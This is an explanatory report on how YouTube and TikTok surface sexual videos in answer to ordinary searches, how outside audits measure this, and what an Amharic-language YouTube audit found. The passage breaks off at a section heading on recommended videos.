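# Sexual videos in answer to ordinary searches: how video platforms surface them and how audits measure it

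## Search, suggested searches and related videos, and what an audit of them is

Video platforms such as YouTube and TikTok sometimes show sexual videos to people who have given no sign of wanting them. Sexual clips can turn up when a person searches for the title of a religious song, the word "doctor", or the name of a children's show. These searches are called benign queries because nothing in their wording shows a wish for sexual material. Sexual videos can also appear when someone taps a suggested search or lets the platform pick the next video. Researchers measure the problem from outside by sending a platform many ordinary searches and recording the results. The fullest study of this kind, published in 2024, examined YouTube searches in Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia.

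### Four surfaces

A surface is a place where the platform chooses what to show. Four surfaces matter here, and they differ in how much the user has asked for.

A search results page lists videos in response to words the user typed, so the videos can at least be compared with a stated request. Suggested searches are queries that the platform offers before or while the user types. YouTube's help page *Find videos faster* calls them search predictions. YouTube bases them on the letters typed so far, what other people search for (including topics trending in the area) and sometimes the user's own past searches and viewing. It withholds predictions that are unpopular, very new or against its policies, and users can report bad ones. TikTok also places ready-made queries on the videos themselves, so a user can run a search with one tap without having written the query. According to *TikTok Search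 Recommendations* (2025), a study of that feature, the company discloses little about how it generates or moderates these queries.

The related-video panel is the list of further videos beside or after the one playing, including the one marked "Up Next". The user only has to keep watching to be shown these videos. The feed takes even less effort to reach, because it is the stream of videos shown when someone opens the app. Examples are YouTube's homepage, its Shorts player for short vertical videos, and TikTok's "For You" page. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, an audit of advertising on TikTok, point out that the app opens on the "For You" page by default and that most users spend most of their time there.

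People move between suggested searches, search results and related videos without noticing. Clicking a suggested search opens a page of results, opening a result brings up related videos, and what people watch along the way can change what their feed shows them later.

### How a platform answers a query

YouTube says it receives over 500 hours of video every minute, so no system can analyze every video afresh for every search. *RADAR* (2025), an engineering paper, describes how video platforms narrow the choice in stages instead. A fast, crude program picks roughly a thousand candidates out of billions of videos. A second program cuts these to the low hundreds, and a slower, more precise one ranks the rest.

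The first step works partly by matching words. In *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (2024), a field experiment on a short-video platform, the title gives the search system a direct text match. Platforms also match by meaning, and *CroPS* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works at Kuaishou, the Chinese company behind the app Kwai. One neural network turns the query into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each video. A query and a video on the same subject should end up with similar lists, so the system retrieves the videos whose numbers are closest to the query's. The input for each video is the text of the titles, captions and keywords that the uploader edited, plus any writing that software can read in the picture. The uploader therefore supplies much of the evidence about what a video is. The title, description, tags and thumbnail that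 an uploader attaches are usually called metadata.

These networks learn from past behaviour. A video that people clicked or liked after a query counts as a right answer, and one that the system never displayed can count as a wrong answer. Xie and colleagues noted that when people search for "transformer", most clicks go to videos about the film franchise or machine learning, so videos about electrical transformers rarely appear, get no clicks, and enter the training data as wrong answers. Part of their remedy was to count the videos people watched after rewording a query as right answers to the original query.

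YouTube then ranks the results, and says it weighs relevance, engagement and quality. Relevance is how well a video's title, tags, description and content fit the query. The tags may count for little, because YouTube tells creators that they are "Not important" and mainly help with misspellings. Engagement includes how long people who made the same query watched the video. Quality means signs that a channel has expertise and deserves trust on the topic. For news, politics and medicine, YouTube tries to put authoritative sources first, while for music and entertainment it often also considers freshness or popularity. A search for a children's show presumably counts as entertainment.

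YouTube removes videos that it finds to break its rules, and it keeps age-restricted ones from viewers who are under 18 or signed out. It does not explain on its search page when each check happens relative to ranking. It does describe one safeguard that depends on the query. When it judges that someone is looking for sensitive or graphic material, it blurs the thumbnails and turns off playback within the results. A benign query should not trigger this safeguard, so a sexual thumbnail would appear unblurred to someone who was not expecting it.

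### How it chooses related videos

Platforms have no query to match when they choose related videos. YouTube says its main signal is the video now playing. The other signals come largely from what other people watch. Its *Search & discovery tips* lists which videos are "often watched together" as a signal, along with how much of a channel or topic the viewer watches, so YouTube is likely to suggest more from a familiar channel.

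According to *Estimating Attention Flow in Online Video Networks* (2019), YouTube's recommender in 2010 counted how many people had watched both videos in a pair, which worked well for videos with many views and less well for new or little-watched ones. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a far more elaborate system, now in production at YouTube, that gives each video a short code derived from its text, pictures and sound. Co-watching still affects these codes, because training makes the codes of two videos more similar if people tend to watch both. A language model then takes a viewer's history as a sequence of codes, along with channel names and watch times, and predicts the code of the next video the viewer will click.

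Videos that people watch together need not share a topic, since autoplay and trending pages produce many accidental pairs. *Balancing Semantic Relevance and Engagement in Related Video Recommendations* (Jaspal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a live test on Meta's own platform. Under the old system, which relied mainly on co-watching and similar signals, only 51% of related videos matched the topic of the video being watched. A redesign that also rewarded similar content raised this to 63%. In offline tests, choosing by content alone scored 71.2% for relevance but only 15.5% for engagement, while choosing by shared audience scored 35.1% and 39.0%, which shows why a company might tolerate off-topic videos. Relevance was also much lower when the video being watched was obscure. In one version of the system, it was 34.3% for the least popular tenth of videos and 61.2% for the most popular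 hundredth. These results are not about sexual material, and YouTube's figures may well differ, but they mean that an off-topic video in the panel is normal for such a system and not a sign of a fault.

### What YouTube forbids, restricts and allows

YouTube's *Nudity & Sexual Content Policy* bans pornography and any other depiction of sexual acts, genitals, breasts or buttocks (clothed or not) that is meant for sexual gratification. The same rule applies to cartoons, video games, music and audio, to clips that isolate the sexual parts of ordinary films, and to playlists of such clips. The policy forbids all sexual content involving minors, and YouTube reports child sexual abuse imagery to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

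Milder material may stay up behind an age restriction. YouTube looks at whether breasts, buttocks or genitals are the focal point, whether a pose is meant to arouse, whether the clothing would be unacceptable in public, and whether the sexual imagery is fleeting or prolonged. YouTube's *Age-restricted content* gives lingerie and provocative dancing as examples. But YouTube bans provocative dancing that centres on the dancer's genitals, buttocks or breasts, so some dance videos can be age-restricted and others banned.

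YouTube may also allow sexual content if its main purpose is educational, documentary, scientific or artistic and it is not gratuitous. A documentary on breast cancer may show bare breasts, but clips from it may be removed if they are posted out of context to arouse viewers. A film with a sex scene may be allowed if the uploader names the film, its director and its actors. Because the rule depends on purpose, which YouTube infers partly from the words around the video, policy-violating sexual content (sexual material that the platform's published rules forbid) is hard to identify from the pictures alone. It is even harder to identify for someone who cannot read the title.

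Viewers who want stricter filtering can turn on Restricted Mode, a YouTube setting introduced in 2010. YouTube says it "can help screen out potentially mature content". It is off by default, and YouTube says only a small subset of users, including libraries and schools, have it on. An automated system checks signals such as a video's metadata, its title and the language used in it. The mode also hides age-restricted videos. It is meant to remove detailed depictions of sex, but may leave straightforward sex education and kisses that are not the focus of the video. YouTube acknowledges that the system makes mistakes. It also says that the mode is available in every language but that quality may vary because of differences in cultural norms. A simpler explanation may be that software that reads titles works better in some languages than in others.

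### Exposure that nobody asked for

A site can host sexual material without promoting it. YouTube says it has used classifiers since 2011 to keep racy and violent videos out of its recommendations, including videos it continued to host. Google similarly tries to block sexually explicit suggestions in its search box so that they do not "unintentionally shock or surprise people", but users can still type those searches themselves.

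The number of forbidden videos on a platform doesn't determine how often people see them. A platform might host thousands that almost nobody sees, or a single one that appears under hundreds of common searches. And a video that breaks no rule, such as a properly credited sex scene from a film, is still a bad answer to a search for a nursery rhyme. Deleting forbidden videos helps, but a count of deletions is poor evidence of what people see when they search for ordinary things, so somebody has to run those searches to find out.

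### Audits, test accounts and personalisation

An audit, in the sense used here, is an outside test that varies what goes into a system and records what comes out. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing Algorithms*, a standard overview, define it as repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output to draw conclusions about its inner workings and possible effects. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) criticizes the use of the term for almost any empirical study of an algorithm. In the social sciences, where the method began, an audit was always an experiment, but some studies now called audits only observe and count.

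Auditors often use test accounts, also called sock puppets, which are accounts or scripts that stand in for a user. They are cheap, and the auditor controls everything they do. But the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) warns that they are at best a proxy for what real people do and see.

Test accounts matter because platforms personalise what they show, tailoring it to a user's attributes, preferences and past behaviour. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, stress that personalisation runs in a loop. The platform's choices shape what the user watches, which shapes the platform's next choices, so two accounts that started out identical can drift apart. The feed is the most exposed to this, and search may be less so. YouTube says that search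 and watch history can alter its search results, but a 2023 audit by Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra, cited in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), found no personalisation in YouTube search. That audit concerned election misinformation, after YouTube had introduced special rules for it, so the finding may not hold for every topic.

### Does it happen, how often, and to whom

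An audit can check whether unwanted sexual videos appear at all, how often they appear, or who gets more of them. Each question needs its own study design, and people who quote audits often confuse one with another.

One well-documented case is enough to show that a platform surfaces sexual videos in answer to ordinary searches. The auditor can go straight to the searches that look most suspicious, and public complaints are a good place to start. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) is about ordinary users who bring a system's harmful behaviour to light. But such cases can't show how often the problem occurs, because nobody recorded the searches that returned no sexual videos. Failing to find a case is also only weak evidence that the problem doesn't occur.

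To measure how often searches return sexual videos, an auditor needs to know the total number of videos checked as well as the number that were sexual. The auditor chooses a list of queries by a rule that does not depend on the results, decides how many videos to record for each query, and counts every one, sexual or not. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends scraping for this kind of measurement, which means using a script to load the pages and save what is on them. The resulting proportion applies only to those queries. How often real people run into sexual videos also depends on what they type and how far they scroll. To measure that, the institute suggests crowd-sourced audits, in which volunteers record what they see in their own use.

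The hardest is to whom. Suppose that an account posing as a teenager gets more sexual videos than one posing as a forty-year-old. If the two also watched different things, the difference may come from the watching and have nothing to do with age. Morosini and colleagues put the quantity of interest as

Δ = E(Y | s₁, π) − E(Y | s₀, π)

where Y is the outcome, such as the share of sexual videos; s₁ and s₀ are two values of something the platform can see, such as a stated age of 15 or 40; and π is the account's way of behaving. E stands for the average over many runs. What matters is that π is the same on both sides.

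The study used 1,120 accounts on X, the social network, run by AI agents. The agents played 14 characters, and copies of each character differed only in the age, gender or location that X could see. Averaged over all the characters, these changes made little difference to the political and toxic content in the feed. They sometimes did make a difference for individual characters, but in opposite directions for different characters, so an audit that looked only at the average would have missed it. There were only about twice as many significant effects as chance would produce, so perhaps half of them are flukes, though joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that every character was treated the same.

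Other audits use the same pairing to compare children with adults. Solarova and colleagues matched minor and adult accounts on TikTok by interest, gender, location and period, and *Empire Amplifier* (2026) reports a comparison of what YouTube recommends to Kyrgyz children and to Kyrgyz adults. The TikTok study collected 7,095 videos, but from only three pairs of accounts over ten days. Videos shown to one account are not independent of each other, so the number of pairs matters more than the number of videos for a claim about minors in general. Language is harder to test than age, because an auditor can change an account's age without changing the search, but changing the language also changes the query and the videos that could answer it.

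## Why an ordinary query can return sexual videos

A sexual video can appear in the results for a children's show because the uploader put the show's name in the title, the platform had almost nothing more relevant to return, or its software misread the query. Often two or three of these causes act together, and nobody outside the company can see the ranking scores that would separate them. Auditors have to work out the causes from the titles, descriptions, thumbnails, view counts and other videos on the page. From that evidence they can see fairly clearly when uploaders have misused a show's name or when relevant videos are scarce, but they mostly have to infer the influence of clicks, weak language software and limited moderation.

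### Uploaders borrow popular names

The most direct cause is an uploader attaching a popular name to an unrelated video. Search systems rely heavily on the uploader's text, so a false title can make the video appear in searches for that name.

An early case involved related videos rather than search. In 2012 YouTube still let people post a video as a response to someone else's, and it put these responses almost automatically at the top of the suggestions for the original. Some women, soon known as "reply girls", realised that a response to a hit video would reach part of its audience. They posted short clips in which they made a few comments, sometimes irrelevant ones, and titled each clip "Re:" plus the name of the popular video. Their thumbnails showed their cleavage. The best-known reply girl reportedly made about $100 from a typical clip and close to $1,000 from a few.

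Reply girls wore low-cut tops, which is far from pornography, but their case is useful because YouTube later removed the incentive to make such videos. In March 2012 the company announced that it would recommend fewer videos that people watched only briefly. The best-known reply girl expected this to end almost every channel like hers, and the practice did fade. Many viewers had also grown tired of the clips and learned to ignore them, so the new rule may not fully explain the decline.

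The Elsagate controversy of 2017, named after Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*, was closer to the problem of benign queries. Uploaders put Elsa, Spider-Man and other children's characters into cheap animations or sketches with costumed actors. Many were silly and harmless, but others were violent or sexual. The uploaders filled titles and descriptions with the characters' names and general words for nursery rhymes and educational videos so that the videos would appear in search results. Some reached YouTube Kids, a separate app for children. Many had music but no dialogue, so they could spread to any country without translation.

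In August 2017 YouTube stopped paying advertising income on videos that misused family characters, and in November it said it would age-restrict such videos in the main app when someone flagged them. By the end of November it had closed more than 270 accounts and removed over 150,000 videos in a wider clean-up that also covered videos of real children. In 2021 *Wired* magazine found similar thumbnails on YouTube's topic and hashtag pages for two games popular with children, though not on YouTube Kids.

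An auditor can detect borrowed names by watching the video and comparing it with its metadata. One wrong name could be a parody or a mistake, but a list of unrelated celebrities and TV shows in the description is hard to explain innocently. The metadata is evidence only of what the uploader did, not of whether the names bring up the video in searches. To test that, the auditor can search for the other names in the description and see if the same video appears.

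### Clicks reward a provocative thumbnail

Borrowing a name gets a video considered, but people still have to click on it. Many viewers pressed "dislike" on the reply girls' clips, and according to press reports at the time, YouTube's system counted this as engagement and ranked the clips higher. The company had favoured videos with many views because it believed this would reward good ones, but a thumbnail can attract clicks even if the video isn't good.

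Counting watch time instead of views helps against misleading thumbnails, because disappointed viewers leave. It works less well when the thumbnail is accurate. Suppose someone searches for a song, notices a sexual thumbnail among the results, and watches the video to the end. That watch time counts in the ranking, so the video now looks like a better answer to a search for that song. If only a few people make the search, a handful of such viewers might be enough to raise the video in the results.

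This account fits what YouTube has published about its ranking, but it remains an inference because outsiders don't get click or watch-time data for individual queries. They can record view counts, but a sexual video's two million views could be a cause of its high ranking or a result of it. A video that keeps a high ranking even though its title and description have little to do with the query is somewhat better evidence, because text matching can't easily explain its position.

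### Too few relevant videos

Sometimes a platform returns sexual videos because it has little else to show for the query. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, used the term "data void" for search terms where the available relevant material is limited, non-existent or deeply problematic. They worried mainly about people deliberately exploiting these voids. Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* describes people who built up a body of material around a new term to draw in anyone who searched for it. A longer report, Golebiewski and boyd (2019), calls data voids "a security vulnerability" that somebody has to manage.

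The classic data void is an obscure query, but a common one like "doctor" can also have few good answers in a given language. The risk is highest in low-resourced languages, which have little digital text and few language tools, even if many people speak them. A system that retrieves the videos closest to the query will still fill the page, even if those videos are a poor match.

*Into the Void* (Nigatu, Abdelkadir and colleagues, 2025) examines this in Amharic, which has an estimated 57.5 million speakers, and Tigrinya, a language of Ethiopia and Eritrea with about 10 million. The team began with 35 diseases and conditions that matter in the region (the counts in their table add up to 38). Native speakers wrote queries about prevention, symptoms, treatment and cure, with two to four versions per condition to cover different spellings, paraphrases and alternative names. They wrote 219 queries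 in Amharic and 246 in Tigrinya. The team saved the top ten YouTube results for each query, which gave them 1,560 different videos from 728 channels. If every query returned ten videos, the average video appeared about three times in the 4,650 results. Some repetition is natural because many of the queries reword each other, but the pool of videos was evidently not large.

On TikTok, the team searched only for the names of the conditions, because the company's research interface takes single keywords. The interface also required uploader locations, so the team chose Ethiopia and four countries with Ethiopian and Eritrean communities: the United States, the United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They collected 397 different videos from October to December 2024.

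Software then extracted the main themes from the titles and descriptions, and the researchers watched 50 of the most-viewed videos, 40 from YouTube and ten from TikTok. Food, natural remedies and religion dominated. A query about medication for anxiety returned a prayer video that ran for over an hour and a half and had 1.8 million views. Only two of the 50 videos cited any sources, and neither platform had verified any of the creators as a medical source. YouTube lets health professionals apply for recognition only in a short list of countries, none in Africa. Hospitals and public bodies in other countries can also apply, though it may take months. YouTube's preference for authoritative medical sources can't help much if few exist in Amharic.

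Nigatu and colleagues sorted the results that didn't match their queries into five kinds, starting with those that involved the least human manipulation:

- Borrowed medical terms. Searches for HPV, the human papillomavirus, returned videos about computer problems (including computer viruses), videos about acid reflux, and sexual advice that broke YouTube's rules.
- Similar medical terms. The Amharic for anaemia resembles the term for blood pressure, and searches for the first returned videos about the second.
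- Sensitive conditions. An Amharic query about curing syphilis repeatedly brought up videos in Arabic and English, perhaps because few people make videos on a taboo subject in Amharic.
- Critical conditions. Searches about cancer returned promises of quick natural cures, including a fruit said to kill cancer within minutes.
- Non-medical terms. A meningitis query returned a video about the evil eye, whose uploader had added hashtags for popular TV shows and political figures.

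The HPV result matters most here because a person with a medical question got sexual material that YouTube forbids. The error may not have been random, since HPV is sexually transmitted and a system that matches by meaning could have treated sexual advice as closely related to the query. The study doesn't report how many of the 1,560 videos were sexual, so it is evidence that this happens but not of how often. The explanations are also the researchers' own interpretation of the results. Only one person labelled each of the 50 videos, and the team picked them by popularity, not at random.

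Nigatu and colleagues used these cases to develop the idea of a "data horizon", the zone just before a data void, where results are already getting worse although no one has set out to exploit the gap. They say five conditions create it: little digital material in the language, a subject where bad information is dangerous, no working way to verify creators, the use of social platforms as search engines, and a cultural setting for which the system wasn't designed. The idea is helpful because it draws attention to searches that go badly wrong without anyone intending it. But the researchers don't measure where the horizon lies, and they are not quite consistent about it, since they place it before active manipulation begins yet include the uploader with the TV hashtags among its causes.

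An auditor can recognise a shortage of relevant videos when results are in the wrong language, the same few videos appear under many different queries, or relevance drops sharply after the first few results. These signs are not conclusive, because the search system may have failed to find relevant videos that do exist.

### Words that the software misreads

A search may miss relevant videos because of how the software handles the language. For example, people writing Amharic or Tigrinya often use the English name of a disease but spell it in Ge'ez, the script of both languages. The word then shares no characters with the English original, so simple text matching can't connect the two. Some diseases also have a local name. Cancer has one in both languages, and people use it alongside the English word. Titles can mix scripts too, and Nigatu and colleagues found a Tigrinya video about cancer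 with its title in both Tigrinya and English.

The opposite confusion occurs with anaemia. The Amharic term is *dem manes*, literally "blood decline", and the term for high blood pressure is *dem bezat*, so a system that matches words will find *dem* in both. A system that matches by meaning should do better, but it needs enough Amharic text to learn that the two phrases name different conditions.

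The same weakness could let sexual videos through filters such as Restricted Mode, because software that misreads an innocent Amharic title will probably misread a sexual one too. This is an inference, since the study tested searches, not filters. Spelling variants are less well documented than borrowed words. The researchers wrote extra queries to allow for different spellings but did not list spelling among their five kinds of mismatch.

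This cause is fairly easy to test. The auditor searches for the same thing in two spellings, or under both its local name and its borrowed one. If one version returns good videos and the other returns rubbish, the good videos existed and the software failed to connect them with the other query. If both return rubbish, a shortage of good videos is the more likely explanation.

### Fewer moderators in small languages

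Some of the sexual videos in these results break the platform's own rules, and the platform should have removed them. A common explanation for why they remain is that companies employ too few moderators who understand smaller languages. The best public figures on this come from the European Union. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report at least every six months and to describe their moderators' qualifications and languages, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

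For each official EU language, Google's *EU DSA Report* (2023) counted the YouTube moderators who reviewed at least ten videos in that language in the first half of 2023. There were 15,142 for English, 507 for Spanish, nine for Bulgarian and none for Maltese. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) reports the same measure for the first half of 2025.

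| Language of the videos | January–June 2023 | January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 15,142 | 3,198 |
| Spanish | 507 | 525 |
| German | 231 | 246 |
| Polish | 99 | 248 |
| Estonian | 7 | 38 |
| Bulgarian | 9 | 23 |
| Slovak | 5 | 6 |
| Irish | 0 | 3 |
| Maltese | 0 | 0 |
| No language needed | counted under English | 6,908 |

Much of the fall in English comes from a change in counting. Until August 2024 YouTube counted reviewers of material that requires no language under English, and it now lists them separately as "agnostic". A moderator who reviews videos in several languages appears in several rows, so adding up a column counts some people more than once. YouTube put its worldwide total in June 2025 at over 8,600 full-time equivalents. The table counts people who reviewed videos posted in a language, sometimes with translation tools, so some of them may not speak it.

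Google gives adult content as its example of material that language-agnostic reviewers handle. A reviewer can recognise a pornographic film without knowing Estonian, which weakens the usual argument that such videos get through because too few reviewers speak small languages. Language matters more when the sexual content is in the speech or the title, as it may have been in the sexual advice returned for "HPV", and when a reviewer has to decide whether a video with nudity is educational.

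Raw moderator counts also don't account for how much video there is to review. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared the number of moderators with the volume of content, using a random sample of about 26,000 YouTube videos to estimate each language's share. According to The Media Leader, a news site for the media industry, YouTube had proportionately more moderators for most of the languages it covered than for English. Most of the reports behind that comparison counted language-agnostic reviewers as English, which would have overstated English staffing, so those languages' advantage may have been larger than it appeared. On X, by contrast, Arabic and Spanish each received about 7% of the moderation that English did.

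This doesn't answer the question for Amharic or Tigrinya, which don't appear in the tables because they are not official EU languages. The reports also contain little about the software, which matters more than the moderators because it first detects most of the content that YouTube acts on. The EU rules require accuracy figures for each official language. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the reports for the second half of 2025 and found that YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat had given the figures by country instead. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content. YouTube listed 6,024 agnostic moderators without explaining what they do.

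YouTube's figure for recall, the share of rule-breaking items that the software catches, was 0.0015 for user content. Taken literally, this means that the software missed more than 99.8% of violations. That is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that software first detects most of the content Google acts on, so the company probably calculated the figure in an unusual way. The figure also doesn't help establish whether the filters work worse in one language than in another.

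YouTube's global averages are no better for this purpose. The company samples views to estimate what share go to videos that break its rules, and Google reported nine or ten in every 10,000 for the second quarter of 2023, excluding spam. If a language accounted for one view in a thousand and had ten times the average violation rate elsewhere, it would raise a global rate of 0.100% to only about 0.101%, a change too small to notice.

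If a platform had too few moderators, outsiders would see forbidden videos stay up for months and collect many views. An auditor can note a video's upload date, report it and time its removal. But a slow removal could also result from the software, the reporting system or a disagreement about the rules, so it is plausible but unproven that a shortage of moderators puts sexual videos into Amharic search results.

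### Suggestions that come from other people's searches

YouTube's search suggestions can also lead users to sexual material. If enough people type the same query, YouTube can suggest it to others. In November 2017, during the Elsagate controversy, dozens of users found that typing the first words of an ordinary how-to question brought up suggestions about the sexual abuse of children. Tubefilter, a news site about online video, reported that these were the top two suggestions. YouTube called the result "awful", removed the suggestions and said it was investigating how they had appeared.

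People saw the suggestions on various devices and in private browsing windows, so the suggestions probably did not come from the users' own histories. BuzzFeed News, which broke the story, suspected that a group had searched for the phrases repeatedly to move them up the list. The phrases were oddly specific, which makes this explanation plausible but unproven. Once a shocking suggestion is visible, people may tap it out of curiosity or disgust, and each tap could count as another search. A phrase that first appeared through a small coordinated effort, or even by accident, might then become more popular without further coordination. However the phrases became popular, the filter that should have blocked them also failed.

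The incident shows that YouTube could suggest such a query to people who hadn't asked for it. It doesn't show what videos appeared when someone followed the suggestion. An auditor would have to record those separately, as with the ready-made queries that TikTok places on its videos. Suggestions also leave less evidence than videos, which have an upload date and an address. A suggestion can vanish within hours, and the only trace may be a screenshot. A useful record therefore includes the exact letters typed, the time, the place and whether the browser was signed in. Repeating the test in several fresh sessions helps to rule out the user's own history as the cause, but only the platform's search logs could show whether a campaign caused the suggestion.

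## A complete audit: Amharic searches on YouTube

Nigatu and Raji (2024), in *I Searched for a Religious Song in Amharic and Got Sexual Content*, studied whether ordinary searches lead people to sexual videos. They interviewed 15 women who use YouTube in Amharic about how they come across such videos and what they do about them. They also collected thousands of videos that YouTube returned for ordinary queries or recommended beside the sexual videos they found. This collection shows what YouTube offered when no viewing history could influence the results.

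### What the women were looking for

The researchers found participants through social media, women's rights groups in Ethiopia and their own contacts. They interviewed only women because they expected women to suffer most from this kind of exposure. Twelve of the 15 lived in Ethiopia, two in the United States and one in the United Arab Emirates. All were between 18 and 30 and had a degree or were studying for one. Nigatu, a native Amharic speaker, held the interviews remotely in a mix of Amharic and English. She then summarized the recordings in 936 short phrases, which the two researchers sorted into themes.

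The paper's title comes from a woman who searched for a religious song before praying one morning and got sexual content. The same thing happened when she searched for literature. Other women got sexual content when they searched for Amharic films, romance films, music or particular Ethiopian artists. Two got sexual videos as the "Up Next" recommendation after watching something harmless, such as a talk show, and three got sexual or violent videos on YouTube Shorts.

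Most of the women had a low opinion of Amharic search in general. Eight complained that it was horrible, took a lot of scrolling, or returned unrelated videos and clickbait. Three said that it worked badly unless they knew the exact title and the uploader's spelling, and one of them said that a missing space could spoil a search. Amharic words have many possible spellings in Latin letters, so another woman accepts whatever spelling YouTube suggests, even when she would write it differently. All but one of the women had received results in languages such as Spanish, Russian, Hindi or Turkish, and one said she sometimes asks herself whether she is still on YouTube.

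These complaints fit the explanation that the software handles Amharic poorly, but the women disagreed about which script works better. Two found Latin letters worse than Ge'ez, and one found them better.

Seven had seen explicit Amharic words on the site. One of them found that such words are censored in English, but that in Amharic "there are no guardrails". Two had noticed that some uploaders blur an explicit picture but leave explicit Amharic writing in place, as if they expected only the picture to cause trouble.

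### Reports, skipping and separate accounts

Seven of the women had reported sexual videos to YouTube. Two women in the study heard that YouTube had removed a video they reported, but the paper doesn't list either among the seven, so those videos may not have been sexual. YouTube told another woman that the video she reported was not harmful. Three others got no feedback, though two of them said they hadn't checked. Two had "lost hope after repeated failed attempts".

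One participant, a former content moderator for a large social media company, had also lost interest in reporting. This person suspected that material in their language gets low priority, either because the software fails or because too few users report it. Five women asked who gets to decide what is fair or harmful. One felt that the companies apply their own idea of right and wrong and that her view doesn't count.

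Most of the other ways of coping were small habits. Four women used YouTube's option to stop recommending something, and three skipped past the videos. One of the three moved on as fast as she could because she believed even hovering over a video would bring more like it.

One woman had the most elaborate arrangement, with separate Google accounts for religious material, education and entertainment, each with its own subscriptions. She didn't want anything disturbing to appear while she was watching a sermon or a lecture. She still found search unsatisfactory because her account for Orthodox Christian material sometimes returned Muslim videos, though she didn't mind that. If YouTube personalises search as little as the 2023 election audit found, separate accounts would improve her recommendations more than her search results.

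The women's accounts are good evidence that exposure happens during ordinary use, but fifteen interviews can't show how many Amharic speakers have had such experiences. Recruiting through women's rights groups may have brought in women with more to report than most, and the interviewer asked directly about harmful content. The accounts still gave the researchers a reason to check the platform itself.

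### Collecting the videos

Nigatu and Raji assembled 61 queries from popular YouTube searches in Ethiopia, searches adapted from earlier audits, and harmless tags they found on sexual videos. Amharic speakers write online in both Ge'ez and Latin script, so the researchers used both. They then gathered four kinds of material.

| Material | How the researchers collected it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | The top 50 for each query, in each of five countries | 9,313 videos |
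| Related videos | Everything YouTube recommended beside each sexual video found by searching | 3,336 videos |
| Channels | Descriptions, locations, view counts and other details of channels behind the sexual videos | 120 channels |
| Comments | Those on three popular videos from a single channel | 406 comments |

The researchers collected the search results through YouTube's API, an interface that lets a program request data without loading the web page. They gave the API a latitude and longitude for each of the five countries, all common places for Ethiopians to live: Ethiopia, the United States, the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. On the website itself, they used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. They didn't need a VPN for the United States because they collected those data there.

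The researchers stayed signed out, cleared all browser data before every query and used a private window. These precautions reduce personalisation, so the results should resemble what YouTube shows a new visitor. Someone with years of viewing history might see more or fewer sexual videos.

The collection ran from December 2022 to April 2023. From February to July 2023, people in Ethiopia couldn't reach YouTube without a VPN, so for part of the study, many users there probably appeared to be somewhere else. The results collected for "Ethiopia" may therefore differ from what they saw. Three of the women noticed more videos in other languages, but none of the three reported a change in how much harmful material they saw.

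Nigatu opened the videos from both searches and recommendations and labelled them by their title, thumbnail, sound and picture. The labelling and analysis lasted until July 2023.

The researchers report 9,313 results, although 61 queries with 50 results each in five countries would give 15,250. Some queries may have returned fewer than 50 videos, or the researchers may have removed duplicates, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

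### Sexual videos among the search results

Of the 31 queries in Latin script, 19 returned sexual videos, each with 2 to 10 in the top 50 results. The paper reports that 17 of 31 queries in Ge'ez script did, each with 1 to 12.

The reported total is 61 queries, but two lists of 31 would make 62. The caption to the query list probably explains the difference. One of the popular searches contained a misspelt English word with no Amharic equivalent, so the researchers ran it only in Latin letters. That leaves 30 queries in Ge'ez, and "17 of 31" is probably a slip for 17 of 30. The correction raises the Ge'ez share from 55% to 57%, still below the 61% for Latin script.

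More than half of the queries in each script returned at least one sexual video, but most of the videos on any page were not sexual. If all 31 Latin-script queries returned 50 videos each, or 1,550 in total, the ranges put the sexual share between about 3% and 12%. The 19 affected queries returned at least 46 sexual videos (ten for one query and two for each of the others) and at most 182 (two for one query and ten for each of the others). The same calculation for 30 Ge'ez queries gives about 2% to 13%. These figures are approximate because the paper doesn't specify whether a query's count comes from one country or combines all five.

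"Doctor" was the worst query in Latin script. In Ge'ez script, the worst was the name of a children's show, followed by "Habesha Doctor". "Habesha" is a term for communities in Ethiopia and Eritrea that speak Semitic languages, including Amharic. The Latin-script list included both English words and Amharic words written in Latin letters. "Doctor" is an ordinary English word, so it doesn't by itself indicate that the user wants anything Ethiopian. Perhaps the location that the researchers sent with the query affected the results, but the study doesn't break down the search counts by country.

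Where sexual videos rank matters more than how many appear, since few people read all 50 results. When the researchers searched for "Doctor" in Ge'ez script, a sexual video came fifth. The four results above it were from a medical channel run by Ethiopian doctors, an entertainment talk show, a news channel and a talk show with a psychiatrist as guest. In a Latin-script search for a famous television show, the first three results were episodes and the fourth was a sexual video.

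The sexual video under "Doctor" came from a channel whose name began with "Dr.", so simple text matching could have put it there. A shortage of relevant videos is a weak explanation for either page. YouTube ranked some relevant videos above the sexual one under "Doctor", and the famous show on the second page presumably has more than three episodes on the site.

In both cases the thumbnail was a neutral picture of a woman with explicit Amharic writing on it. A reviewer who can't read Amharic might have seen nothing wrong. That strengthens the argument that YouTube needs moderators who know the language, at least for this kind of video. The language barrier does less to explain the other material in the collection, which included sex scenes cut from films and leaked recordings of people having sex.

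Sexual videos also appeared outside the main list. In a search for an Ethiopian celebrity, one appeared in the "People also watched" box. When Nigatu searched for the titles of some collected videos to help with labelling, YouTube sometimes returned graphic pornography from outside Ethiopia. In one case, the software confused two languages. The title contained an Amharic expression of astonishment that sounds like a common English word, and the search returned playlists named after the English word, with pornographic thumbnails. These title searches were not benign queries, because the titles came from videos under examination.

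### What YouTube recommended next

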